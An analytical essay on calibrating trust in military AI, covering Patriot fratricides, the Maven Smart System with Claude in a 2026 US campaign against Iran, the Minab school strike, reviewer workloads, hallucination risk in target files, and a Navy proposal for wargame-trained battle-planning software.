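All these measurements rest on the assumption that an output is either right or wrong. C. Anthony Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a monograph for the US Army War College, argues that this assumption fails for much of what commanders will want from AI. If a model labels an object a tank, an analyst can check the image, but if it recommends a course of action, a plan for which forces do what, nobody can know beforehand whether the plan will work. Even the result may not show whether the recommendation was sound, because a plan that fails may have been the best available, and one that succeeds may have rested on a false pattern in the data.

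Pfaff warns that commanders who trust the outputs that agree with their experience can reinforce their existing biases. He proposes judging how well the people, data and software together fit the situation they work in. In his example, a model flags a group of armoured vehicles because they are too spread out for defence and too irregular for attack. Staff suspect a feint, or an effort to protect something valuable nearby. They have the model search for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support either explanation, and the model revises its assessment as reports arrive.

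Pfaff divides fit into three kinds, and the example illustrates each. Representational fit means the system helps people understand the situation, in the example by drawing attention to an odd formation that staff might have dismissed. Inferential fit means it helps them form plausible explanations and reason about them. Adaptive fit means decisions improve as feedback comes in.

The framework describes a staff's work better than an accuracy score does, but plausibility is a risky standard. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors are now often plausible but false outputs, the kind a busy reader is most likely to miss. Pfaff presents fit as a complement to reliability, and a staff would need both. A staff cannot score a whole plan, but it can score the predictions within it, such as whether an enemy reserve will move within 12 hours. A commander would learn more from how often such predictions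 had come true than from how plausible the system's reasoning seemed.

### What the Air Force should change first

The Air Force wants its people to work with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. Patrick Tucker writes in *Will airmen trust AI?* (2026) that making leaders and operators comfortable with these agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. People in the debate emphasise different parts of that list, mostly without proposing an order.

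A test pilot argues for doctrine in War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*. He flew with collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to accompany piloted ones, and found that his instinct to stop a test at any surprise no longer helped, because an AI agent's unexpected action may be correct. He wants a manual that tells operators to judge each surprise on its merits and that expresses risk as a probability, based on how hard the task is for the agent and how much attention the operator can spare. Those probabilities could be no more reliable than the tests used to estimate them.

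Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, regards simulations and exercises as the key to trust in the same aircraft (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). Hawley's experience with Patriot suggests that such training has a limit, because the extreme situations in which a person most needs to step in are also the hardest to simulate.

*DAF Issues New Workforce Plan to Build AI-Ready Force* (Collins, 2026) reports that the Air Force also plans to teach all its personnel the basics of AI. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a moderate background in AI followed its advice more readily than people with almost none, which gives some reason for caution. Their survey compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course, so its results cannot be used to predict the plan's effect. The Air Force could measure that effect cheaply by testing airmen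 on a mix of right and wrong AI outputs before and after the training.

Major General Luke Cropsey favours permitting narrow uses of AI first. He argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that operators then still have a good idea of what the results should look like and can check the AI's work. Michael Hiatt, technology chief of the counter-drone company Epirus, expects people to start inside the decision loop and eventually move outside it. He told a September conference that trust is crucial when a crew has only seconds to respond (Barrett, 2026, *‘It’s not science fiction’*). Epirus has a commercial interest in that trust, but it is true that a crew with a few seconds cannot sort good outputs from bad. Officers reviewing targets in the 2026 war with Iran would have had the same difficulty if they had too little time for each target. Whoever permits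 the use of AI under such time limits has in practice decided to accept every output, and needs test results good enough to justify that.

Patriot's history suggests that wider permissions should come last. When the Army first fielded the system in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army came to rely on automatic mode while reducing training and assigning less experienced crews. One case is not enough to determine the order for the Air Force, but it fits Hawley's more general advice to extend trust gradually, one kind of situation at a time.

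### Whether explanations calibrate trust

Many proposals for trustworthy AI assume that people will rely on a system appropriately if it explains itself. Joe Chapa, the Air Force's director of innovation, doubts that transparency is enough. He prefers to build trust through leadership, culture and risk management, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Bruce Nagy, a Navy research engineer, also argues that explanation is not enough and wants planning software proven in wargames and live tests.

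Explanations improve calibration only if they widen the difference between how often people accept correct recommendations and how often they accept wrong ones. Suppose the discriminating user from the earlier example now gets a fluent explanation with every recommendation. The user accepts 78 of the 80 correct recommendations, up from 72, and 12 of the 20 wrong ones, up from 5. Total acceptance rises from 77 to 90, and a questionnaire would probably show more trust, but sound decisions fall from 87 to 86 and the user acts on more than twice as many errors.

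The Tornado case shows that even a truthful explanation can mislead. Patriot could have displayed that the object's flight profile matched an anti-radiation missile and that it had not answered the IFF query. Both statements would have been true and would have encouraged the crew to fire. To have reason for doubt, the crew needed to know that the criteria also fitted a descending jet, that IFF had performed poorly in exercises, and that there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. With a learned model, an explanation may also sound convincing without describing how the model reached its answer.

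An explanation is therefore more useful if it helps people find errors, for example by showing the next most likely classification or a missing input. After 2003, the Army began teaching Patriot crews to query the system for evidence for and against its classifications, but it did not substantially lengthen their training. In 2017, Hawley reported that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

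## Language models in US targeting during the 2026 war with Iran

The US air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026 and lasted 38 days. Staff at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, chose targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir. Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, ran inside Maven. Officials have said a good deal about the campaign's speed, but the Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how well Maven performed.

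### What the software did and what people did

The tank-recognition scores discussed earlier are for Project Maven's vision models. Staff view those models' detections alongside other data on the Maven Smart System. Central Command's version of the system drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. In demonstrations, a vision model draws a yellow box around a possible target in a video feed. A user selects the target, compares the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result on the same screen. Analysts are still responsible for checking the labels.

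Claude's part is less well documented. CSIS describes tools that let users ask questions in ordinary language and analyse documents they upload. A former technology chief for Maven told Katrina Manson, author of a book on the project, that language models can also search thousands of detections for patterns over time and help develop courses of action. These accounts describe what the platform can do, but not which functions staff used against Iran.

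The most specific account comes from The Washington Post, as relayed by Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site. It says that Maven and Claude suggested targets, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) adds that Claude drafted a legal justification for each strike. Officials have been vaguer in public. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said that Maven helped identify top-priority targets and choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. His statement doesn't specify what those people checked before approving a strike.

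Some secondhand accounts credit Claude with more than the evidence supports. War on the Rocks reports that Central Command used it to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But Military Times, citing the Post, reports that the software generated hundreds of coordinates, while US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. Many of that day's targets may have come from lists that planners drew up before the war.

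### What the target counts measure

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference in May that US forces had used Maven to strike "13,000 targets in 38 days" (Breaking Defense, 2026). Vision of Humanity, a conflict research site, attributes the same total to Central Command, along with the figure of 1,000 targets on the first day. Both numbers come from the military, and there appears to be no independent count.

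These figures are at least consistent with each other. The total averages about 342 targets a day, or 324 a day after the first day (12,000 / 37). CSIS estimated a pace of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks, according to Al-Monitor. But Stanley counted targets, while Breaking Defense and War on the Rocks wrote of 13,000 strikes. One target can take several strikes, so the two counts could differ widely.

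CSIS says the first day's pace of 1,000 targets was ten times what was possible before Maven. That is hard to reconcile with War on the Rocks, which puts the pace at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If US forces managed even a third of this pace in 2003, without Maven, then the old limit was well above 100 targets a day. The tenfold figure makes more sense as a claim about how many targets a staff of a given size can process.

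These numbers measure only speed. The published total would be 13,000 whether 1 percent of the targets were misidentified (130 wrong places struck) or 10 percent were (1,300). Breaking Defense's other figure, that Pentagon users went through 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, also measures volume.

To judge accuracy, outsiders would need to know how many targets were misidentified in their files. Investigators could estimate this by examining a random sample of struck sites rather than relying on press reports, which tend to cover only the worst mistakes. They could use the same sample to count how often civilians were present at sites whose files listed none.

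The corrections that reviewers made before strikes would also help, but they are harder to interpret. A reviewer who corrects 1 file in 100 may be working with excellent software or approving files without reading them. Supervisors could find out which by adding files with known errors to the queue.

Damage assessments can also mislead. An assessor who asks only whether the missile destroyed the building it was aimed at would count the strike on a school in the city of Minab as a success.

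### How long a reviewer could spend on each target

The Pentagon has not disclosed how many people reviewed targets in the campaign, so the following calculation is only an illustration. It starts from an assessment, quoted by CSIS, of exercises in 2023 and 2024. According to the assessment, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with Maven and about 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff.

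If each person works one 12-hour shift a day and spends half of it reviewing targets, twenty people supply 20 × 6 = 120 hours of review a day, or 7,200 minutes. For 1,000 targets, that is 7.2 minutes each. The table repeats the calculation for other staff sizes and for two other rates: the campaign's average and the 5,000 targets a day that Maven can reportedly now handle.

| Targets a day | 20 people | 84 people | 2,000 people |
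|---|---|---|---|
| 342 | 21 minutes | 88 minutes | 35 hours |
| 1,000 | 7 minutes | 30 minutes | 12 hours |
| 5,000 | 1.4 minutes | 6 minutes | 2.4 hours |

Seven minutes may be enough to confirm that a set of coordinates matches a building in an image. Finding out that the building has become a school could require getting a newer image, searching other databases and looking for the school's website, which might well take half an hour. On these assumptions, 84 people could make these checks for all 1,000 targets. That is four times the staff of the small cell but less than a twentieth of the staff of the old cell.

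Real reviewers may have had more time, because planners could have examined many first-day targets in the weeks before the war. But the example shows that fast software need not mean short reviews, because commanders can use some of the labour it saves for checking.

The Pentagon cut the staff who worked on protecting civilians. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a programme that began in 2022 and called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Central Command's civilian-harm team has shrunk from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026).

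### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials say more than 150 people died, including around 120 schoolchildren, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Other counts are higher, such as the 168 deaths Iranian state media reported.

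In March, an unnamed official said that a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault, according to a report carried by Michigan Public (2026). The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation. Cooper told Congress in May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings. The findings were still unpublished in late October.

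The public therefore knows about the investigation only through leaks. The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, says that walls separated the school from the compound by about 2017, and that images from 2018 show a football field and markings for children's activities. An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a separate system, and the main targeting database continued to list the site as a Guard facility. The Decoder relays a similar account from the Los Angeles Times. Bloomberg and the Los Angeles Times may have relied on some of the same officials, so their accounts may not independently confirm each other.

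The New York Times reportedly found that targeting officials had used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. But such images would date from around 2019, after the football field appeared. Either the date is imprecise or someone looked at the images without recognising what was in them, a mistake that better record-keeping would not have prevented.

In findings published on 17 September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the compound next door, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission said US forces had acted on intelligence that placed a senior Iranian commander at the site but had not adequately verified it. It judged this reckless and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was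 a war crime.

The White House and the State Department rejected the report. In the replies that Gulf News quotes, they criticize the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, but do not dispute specific findings about the school. President Trump had said in June that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose. The mission's finding is compatible with his statement, because planners can deliberately target a building after failing to find out what it is.

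The leaks attribute the strike to an outdated record of the building, while the UN report attributes it to intelligence about a commander. Both explanations could be true if planners believed that the commander was inside a Guard building.

### Whether AI had a part in the strike

Someone had classified the site as military years earlier, presumably correctly, and the site then changed. AI did not create the outdated record. Claude became available on classified networks only after Palantir and Anthropic announced a partnership in November 2024. Former military officials told the news outlet Semafor that "humans — not AI" were to blame, according to Military Times.

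Maven may still have passed the error on. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If so, it is unclear whether Claude or another part of the platform produced the recommendation.

AI may also have affected how carefully staff checked intelligence. Officials familiar with the investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence tied its software to the strike. Palantir may well be right about its responsibilities under the contract, but staff who believed that the software was checking the age of records had less reason to check it themselves.

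By contrast, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts prompting users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). It is unclear whether this platform was Maven. If both accounts are right, staff relied on software for a check it did not make and also ignored its warnings. Telling them to trust AI less would address only the over-reliance.

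No public evidence shows that an AI system chose the school on its own or ordered the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but that was his opinion, and the inquiry remains unpublished. Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran* reports that a US senator said she had no reason to believe AI was involved in any targeting in the war, though she wanted that established. Her remark conflicts with what Stanley said publicly in May.

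Investigators might be able to settle much of this from Maven's logs, if the logs record what the system displayed about the site, who opened the file and for how long. They could then compare the school's file with those of other first-day targets to see whether it got unusually little attention or whether every file got only a few minutes.

### Errors in fluent text

When an image classifier mislabels a truck as a launcher, an analyst can look at the same image and disagree. A language model writes a paragraph one token at a time, choosing tokens that are likely given its instructions, any documents supplied and the text so far. This procedure does not guarantee that each statement has a source. The model can name a military unit that does not exist, or give precise coordinates that no source supports, in the same confident prose as its correct statements. To find these fabrications, commonly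 called hallucinations, a reader has to trace each statement back to a document.

Reviewing a target file takes time, and small error rates add up. Suppose a file contains 20 statements and each has an independent 99 percent chance of being correct. The chance that the whole file is correct is 0.99^20, or about 82 percent, so around 180 of 1,000 files would contain at least one error. A reviewer with 7.2 minutes per file would have about 22 seconds to check each statement.

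There may already have been one serious case. Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons have asked inspectors general to examine a report that US forces aborted an interdiction mission because intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific contained a possible AI hallucination. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the senators' material does not independently establish what happened.

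Nobody outside the programme knows how often Claude fabricates information in Maven. War on the Rocks cites HalluLens, a benchmark on which models fabricated answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions and invented details about nonexistent things up to 94 percent of the time. Those rates are a poor guide to Claude's performance in Maven. HalluLens, published in April 2025, tested models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Its short questions also test what a model remembers, whereas Maven's users can give Claude documents to work from, which should make fabrication less likely. Even a measured rate for Claude would soon be out of date, because the Pentagon has told its suppliers to remove the model after a dispute over limits on its use.

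Going by the leaks, the error at Minab was in the targeting database, which listed the school as a Guard facility. Even a language model that never hallucinated would have repeated this error when summarising the database, and a reviewer who traced the statement to its source would have found that the database agreed. Only a second source, such as a recent image or the analyst's note from 2019, could have exposed the mistake.

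### The September hearing and the military's replies

Witnesses told members of Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body with one co-chair from each party, hosted the hearing, which Oliverio (2026) covered for Military Times in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The witnesses included researchers and advocates from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, as well as Joe Chapa, now a research fellow at the University of Massachusetts Boston.

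The Minab strike supports their argument if a person approved it, as Cooper's account implies. Human approval provides control only if the person has the time and information to discover that a file is wrong. If the approving officer saw a record that looked current and identified the site as a Guard facility, the officer would probably have approved the strike.

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists no Pentagon official among its witnesses, so the military's answers have to come from other sources. Cooper's answer is that people make the final decisions, a safeguard the witnesses considered insufficient.

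Central Command has also tightened its targeting rules and now makes more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Verification by AI could address the fault at Minab, because software can compare thousands of old records with new images far faster than analysts can, but it could also give staff another reason not to look for themselves.

Central Command could learn how far to rely on the new check by running it on sites whose history is known. If the test set included 200 buildings that had changed from military to civilian use, and the software flagged 180, staff would know it missed about 1 in 10. They would also need to include unchanged buildings to see how often the software raised false alarms.

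## A Navy proposal for battle-planning AI to earn trust in wargames and live tests

Central Command can score a checking tool on sites whose history it knows, but a battle plan has no known outcome to score it against before the battle. *Two Gaps That Need to be Filled in Order to Trust AI* (Bruce Nagy, 2022) proposes that commanders rely on planning software only after it has a record of success in wargames and live tests.

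Nagy, a research engineer at the Navy's weapons centre in China Lake, California, writes about software that recommends courses of action. In his view, such software has learned neither moves and countermoves from professional wargamers nor the actual capabilities of equipment from live operational tests.

### Learning from wargamers and testers

In a wargame, players make decisions for opposing sides, and no real forces move. The blue team usually plays the home side and the red team its opponent. Umpires, called the white cell, know the true position of both sides and decide what happens when they clash.

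Nagy wants the algorithm to play the blue team, the red team and the umpire. As blue, it would plan using intelligence about red that may be wrong, then learn what red actually did. As umpire, it would work out the result and replay the game with changes, such as better intelligence for one side. He prefers wargames to military exercises for training data because exercises are expensive and tend to follow a script, while wargamers can change their strategy as they play.

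Wargamers also make assumptions about equipment, and some will be wrong. Suppose they assume that ground crews need 30 minutes to refuel an aircraft between 90-minute flights. The aircraft can then fly 12 times in 24 hours. If a live test shows that crews in protective suits need 54 minutes, the aircraft can fly only 10 times. A plan that depends on 12 flights will then fail.

Nagy doubts that wargamers and testers share enough of this knowledge. Wargamers talk about strategies and outcomes, while testers talk about requirements and performance. Testers may also never use a product the way wargamers do. His algorithm would turn situations from wargames into scripts for live tests, then use the results to correct the wargames. To persuade both groups to cooperate, he offers wargamers faster set-up and less reliance on dice in umpiring, and offers testers scripts they would otherwise have to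 write.

### Event-verb-event chains

To combine data from both sources, Nagy stores them in one format, the event-verb-event chain. An event is all or part of the state of the game at one moment, described by state variables. A verb is an action that takes time and changes some of those variables. In the simplest version each variable is 1 (yes) or 0 (no):

fuel available = 1 → refuel → aircraft ready = 1

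The event "aircraft ready" can start another segment, in which the aircraft can take off if the runway is also usable. The algorithm builds a plan by joining segments like these until it reaches the commander's goal, and it can reuse a segment from one game in another. A poster by Zhao and Nagy (2019), *Causal Learning in Modeling Multi-segment War Game Leveraging Machine Intelligence*, gives a combat example: if blue has found an opponent, it tracks the opponent with tool A and then targets the opponent with tool B.

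An enemy can stop the refuelling by turning "fuel available" from 1 to 0. Nagy separates the loss of the fuel from the method used to cause it. A bomb, a saboteur or a method nobody has imagined could destroy the fuel, and the aircraft would be stuck in every case. Blue needs some idea of the method to protect the depot, but it can prepare another source of fuel without one.

This is Nagy's best idea for dealing with surprise. He quotes Admiral Chester Nimitz, who said that American wargamers had foreseen everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks. An algorithm might have missed them too, but planners could still have used it to examine what the fleet would do if it lost a carrier's flight deck.

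That question would have helped only partly, because kamikazes also changed how many ships the fleet was likely to lose. A plan that still works after losing one flight deck may fail after losing five. Ones and zeros also leave out quantities, so a nearly empty depot still counts as having fuel. Nagy allows mathematical functions or learned models to represent the verbs, so a full simulation can include quantities. The yes-or-no version is a simpler tool for finding weak points.

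### The nine stages

Nagy divides the algorithm's development into nine stages in three phases.

| Phase | Stage | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Wargaming | 1 | Developers program the game pieces, their performance and part of the umpiring |
| | 2 | Users enter the starting position and the goal of each mission |
| | 3 | The algorithm plans the mission as if there were no opponent |
| | 4 | It plans again with an opponent in the way |
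| | 5 | It repeats stages 2 to 4 for the other side |
| | 6 | It acts as umpire, using both sides' true capabilities, and tries variations |
| | 7 | It compares what each side expected with what happened, and counts attacks on each state variable |
| Testing | 8 | It writes test scripts and corrects its chains with the results |
| Operations | 9 | It recommends plans to units in the field and keeps learning from exercises |

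The testing phase can begin after stage 2, so it overlaps with the wargaming. The algorithm reaches the field only after both the wargamers and the test engineers agree it is ready.

In stage 6 the algorithm looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. For example, suppose that blue can defend either its fuel depot or its runway, and that red can attack either one. Blue's chances of completing its mission are:

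| | Red attacks depot | Red attacks runway |
|---|---|---|
| Blue defends depot | 90% | 30% |
| Blue defends runway | 50% | 90% |

If blue always defends the same target, red will attack the other one. Blue will then succeed 30 percent of the time if it defends the depot and 50 percent if it defends the runway. Blue does best by choosing at random, defending the depot 40 percent of the time and the runway 60 percent. It then succeeds 66 percent of the time whichever target red attacks (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 for the depot, and 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9 for the runway).

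The answer depends on the accuracy of the numbers in the table. If a live test showed that a defended runway gives blue a 60 percent chance under attack instead of 90, blue should defend the runway about 86 percent of the time, and its overall chance would fall to about 56 percent. The algorithm could not have learned this by replaying the wargame with the old number.

In stage 8 the algorithm writes three kinds of test script. For a new refuelling system, the first script would test the system in normal operation. In the second, an opponent would attack the system and its defences would work. In the third, the defences would fail, and testers would see how well the system copes with the damage and where its limits are. An ordinary acceptance test might stop after the first script, from which testers would learn little about how the system performs in combat.

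### Nominal and resilient recommendations

In the field, the algorithm would offer commanders two kinds of plan. A nominal plan succeeds in as many simulated variations of the battle as possible. A resilient plan must also succeed after the enemy unexpectedly sets one state variable to zero. Users set the minimum acceptable probability of success.

The two plans may differ a lot. Say the nominal plan relies on the fuel depot and works 95 percent of the time if the depot survives, but only 10 percent of the time if it doesn't. The resilient plan holds back some tanker aircraft as a reserve, and works 85 percent of the time with the depot and 75 percent without it. If *q* is the chance of losing the depot, the resilient plan is better when

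0.85(1 − q) + 0.75q > 0.95(1 − q) + 0.10q, so q > 0.10 / 0.75 ≈ 0.13

A commander should therefore choose the resilient plan if the chance of losing the depot is above about 13 percent. The algorithm can estimate that chance by counting how often opponents destroyed the depot in its games, but a real enemy may attack depots far more often than wargamers do. The comparison is still useful because the commander can more easily judge whether the risk is above 13 percent than estimate it exactly.

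### Facts, assumptions, absent data and surprises

Nagy traces the complexity of battle to four kinds of factors. Facts are things a side depends on knowing, such as the range of its own aircraft. Assumptions cover conditions that may vary, such as the weather or the enemy's priorities. Absent data are facts that do not reach the planner, perhaps because a sensor failed or someone made a mistake. Surprises are anything not anticipated under the other three categories.

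In Nagy's slides for the 2022 talk, each category also describes how information relates to the training data. Facts are in the data, assumptions are permitted variations on the data, absent data are holes in the data, and surprises lie outside the data. He later turned to measuring training data directly.

Under these categories, more training cannot remove every surprise. Once wargamers have played an unexpected attack, the algorithm can learn from it, but the attack is then no longer a surprise in Nagy's sense. For events that appear in no game or test, he relies on the algorithm to generalise from similar ones. He also admits that nobody can predict how a model will behave on inputs outside its limits, and concludes that nobody can trust it there. He therefore wants safeguards that detect such inputs and a resilient plan for when they occur. The detector may be the hardest part to build,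 since the target recogniser in the Air Force's 2021 test was overconfident and did not flag its input as unfamiliar.

### How many failures the algorithm can check

Nagy expects a chain to contain thousands of state variables. He argues that the algorithm has time during training to search them for those whose loss would do the most damage. It would focus especially on very important variables that opponents seldom attack, since a real enemy might surprise blue by attacking them.

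With 1,000 variables, there are 1,000 ways to lose one. If the algorithm runs 1,000 simulations for each loss and each takes a millisecond, checking them all takes about 17 minutes. But the number of combinations grows quickly:

| Variables lost | Combinations | Time at one second each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 17 minutes |
| 2 | 499,500 | 5.8 days |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 5.3 years |

A thousand processors could check all the triples in about two days. But 1,000 yes-or-no variables have 2^1000 possible states, a 302-digit number, which is too many for any computer to check.

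The algorithm can therefore check single losses easily, but the results can be misleading. Suppose an aircraft can refuel from either a depot or a tanker. If blue loses one, the aircraft can still use the other. An analysis of single losses would therefore rate both as unimportant, although losing them together would ground the aircraft. Nagy's resilient plan only has to survive the loss of one variable, so it could fail if blue lost both.

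Enemies try to cause several losses at once. At Pearl Harbor, Japanese aircraft attacked on the same morning both the battleships and the airfields that should have protected them. Wargamers might well think of such a combination, and the algorithm would then train on it, but wargames and simulated play are not guaranteed to cover every dangerous combination.

Planners could shorten the search by grouping things that one attack would destroy together. If the 1,000 variables belong to 50 sites, checking all 1,225 pairs of sites and 19,600 groups of three takes less than six hours at the same speed. But this works only if planners know what can fail together. More than a dozen of the Navy's drone boats off California stopped in one exercise, even though they were separate vessels.

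### The Pearl Harbor argument

An AI planner that predicted a surprise attack would still be useless if commanders ignored it. Nagy uses Pearl Harbor to argue that a record of success would persuade commanders to commit forces, but that explanations do not.

Nagy relies on a 2018 study by Mark Cancian for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. According to Cancian, people had predicted the attack, but decision-makers did not trust the predictions, partly because Japan seemed unlikely to risk bringing the United States into the war. American codebreakers were also reading Japan's diplomatic messages. Nagy compares the analysts who reviewed this evidence to an explainable AI, because they could explain why they expected an attack but still could not get forces committed. He concludes that software would have done no better without a proven record.

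Nagy presents this hypothetical argument as a series of "what if" questions. Nobody in 1941 had a forecaster with a strong record, so the case cannot show that commanders would have followed one. Cancian's list of causes also weakens the argument. As Nagy quotes him, the Americans suffered from tight controls on access to the decoded messages, gaps in the information, delays, confusion about its meaning, and preconceptions about where an attack might come. A good record might have helped to overcome the preconceptions, but it would not have filled the gaps or delivered a message sooner.

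Nagy also points out that commanders knew of Japan's earlier surprise attack on the Russian fleet at Port Arthur. He places it about five years before Pearl Harbor, but it happened 37 years before, in 1904, so commanders had better reason to discount it than he implies.

The rarity of real attacks also causes a statistical problem, as it did for Patriot. Suppose software decides each week whether to warn a base of an attack. It catches 9 of 10 attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 100 quiet weeks. If attacks come in 1 week out of 1,000, then 10,000 weeks will include 10 attacks. The software will catch 9 of them and give about 100 false alarms. It will be right in 99 percent of weeks, but only 9 of its 109 warnings, or about 8 percent, will be correct.

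A commander can doubt such a warning without the hubris that Nagy fears. An 8 percent chance of attack would justify sending patrols and dispersing aircraft, but probably not moving a whole fleet. To decide, the commander needs the software's record on warnings of surprise attack, not just its record on ordinary recommendations.

*From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College article, warns that a long record of success can also encourage automation bias. Explanations could help users catch the errors. Druce, an explainability researcher interviewed in JED's *Speed Alone Won't Bridge the AI Trust Gap* (2025), agrees with Nagy that people won't use tools they distrust, but wants users to understand a tool well enough to know when to rely on it. A good explanation may help a commander judge whether a system is right this time, in addition to knowing from its record how often it has been right.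 Nagy's algorithm would supply both by showing which causes led to its recommendation and how often similar plans had succeeded in games.

Researchers could test Nagy's claim about persuasion fairly easily by showing some officers the software's record and others an explanation, then comparing how well each group tells sound recommendations from flawed ones. The survey experiment with 9,000 people supports his claim only slightly, because reading that an AI has been extensively tested is very different from watching it succeed for months.

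### Whether a wargame can show that a plan works

The main objection to Nagy's proposal comes from wargamers. He relies heavily on Peter Perla, whose 1987 article *War Games, Analyses, and Exercises* treats those three activities as separate ways for the Navy to evaluate its combat capabilities. Perla values wargames for exploring human decisions and helping players discover "what they don't know they don't know". Nagy accepts that professional wargames do not predict the future or validate courses of action, yet his algorithm would analyse their results to give each plan a likelihood of success.

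If a plan wins 900 of 1,000 simulated games, its estimated success rate is 90 percent, with a sampling error of about 2 percentage points. That margin accounts only for chance within the simulation, not for the possibility that the enemy's missiles are better than those in the simulation or that its commander has a different goal. Nagy's own discussion of the Battle of Midway illustrates the problem. He supposes that a Japanese wargame would have predicted victory nearly 100 percent of the time, because the Japanese did not know that the Americans had broken their code. An algorithm trained on such games would have had an impressive record and recommended the attack.

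Rubel (2006) argues in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* that wargames can produce valid knowledge useful for planning, but also "valid-looking garbage". Statistics could make the garbage harder to recognise, because a 90 percent success rate looks like a measurement even if it is based on an umpire's guess.

Nagy's design makes this worse by having the algorithm umpire the games it plays in. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017) recommends that a wargame's sponsor and key stakeholders should not umpire it or play the blue side, and that an independent board should review the data and the umpiring. The same caution should apply to software. If the algorithm overestimates how well a jammer works, it will recommend plans that use it, then rule as umpire that those plans worked. Umpires who do not use the algorithm should judge a separate set of games withheld from it, much as the Pentagon's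 manual requires independent test data for other kinds of AI.

Finding enough games would be difficult. According to an article from CIMSEC, a maritime security think tank, a US regional command may hold at best one wargame for each of its plans, pitting its commander's favourite course of action against the enemy's most likely one. That is far short of the 29 straight successes needed to show even 90 percent reliability. Records of past exercises could add some data, but according to an older War on the Rocks article, nobody had prepared them for machine learning.

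Nagy proposes having the algorithm play against itself, as the best Go programs have done. But no one knows the rules of the next war as exactly as programmers know the rules of Go. A million games based on the same wrong assumption about a missile are not a million independent trials. Nagy leaves open whether self-play can reduce the number of surprises.

Live tests would correct some of the errors, mainly those about American equipment, because the enemy's equipment is usually unavailable for testing and its intentions can never be tested. Zhao and Kendall (2019), summarising earlier Navy research on automated wargames in *Modeling Large-Scale Warfighter Cognitive Reasoning and Decision-Making Using Machine Learning*, report that planners usually have little or no data about an opponent's intent, and that the data they do have are often misleading. Even results for American equipment may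 not carry over to combat. Thompson (1982) warned in *Did We Learn Anything From That Exercise?* that the artificial conditions of naval exercises distort what forces can do.

The objection is much weaker when wargamers use the algorithm to find flaws. If red discovers that it can stop blue's attack by destroying one fuel depot, and nothing in the real world would prevent that, blue has learned something useful, even if nobody knows how likely red is to try it. A wargame can show that a plan has a weakness without proving that another plan is safe. Wargames could therefore support Nagy's search for neglected but important variables, but his success rates would need evidence from outside the game.

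### What others have tried since

Nagy's paper does not report a trial of the full nine-stage process, and no such trial appears to be public. The paper mentions a prototype that ran event-verb-event chains on computers with little processing power, but this does not show that the software's plans are good.

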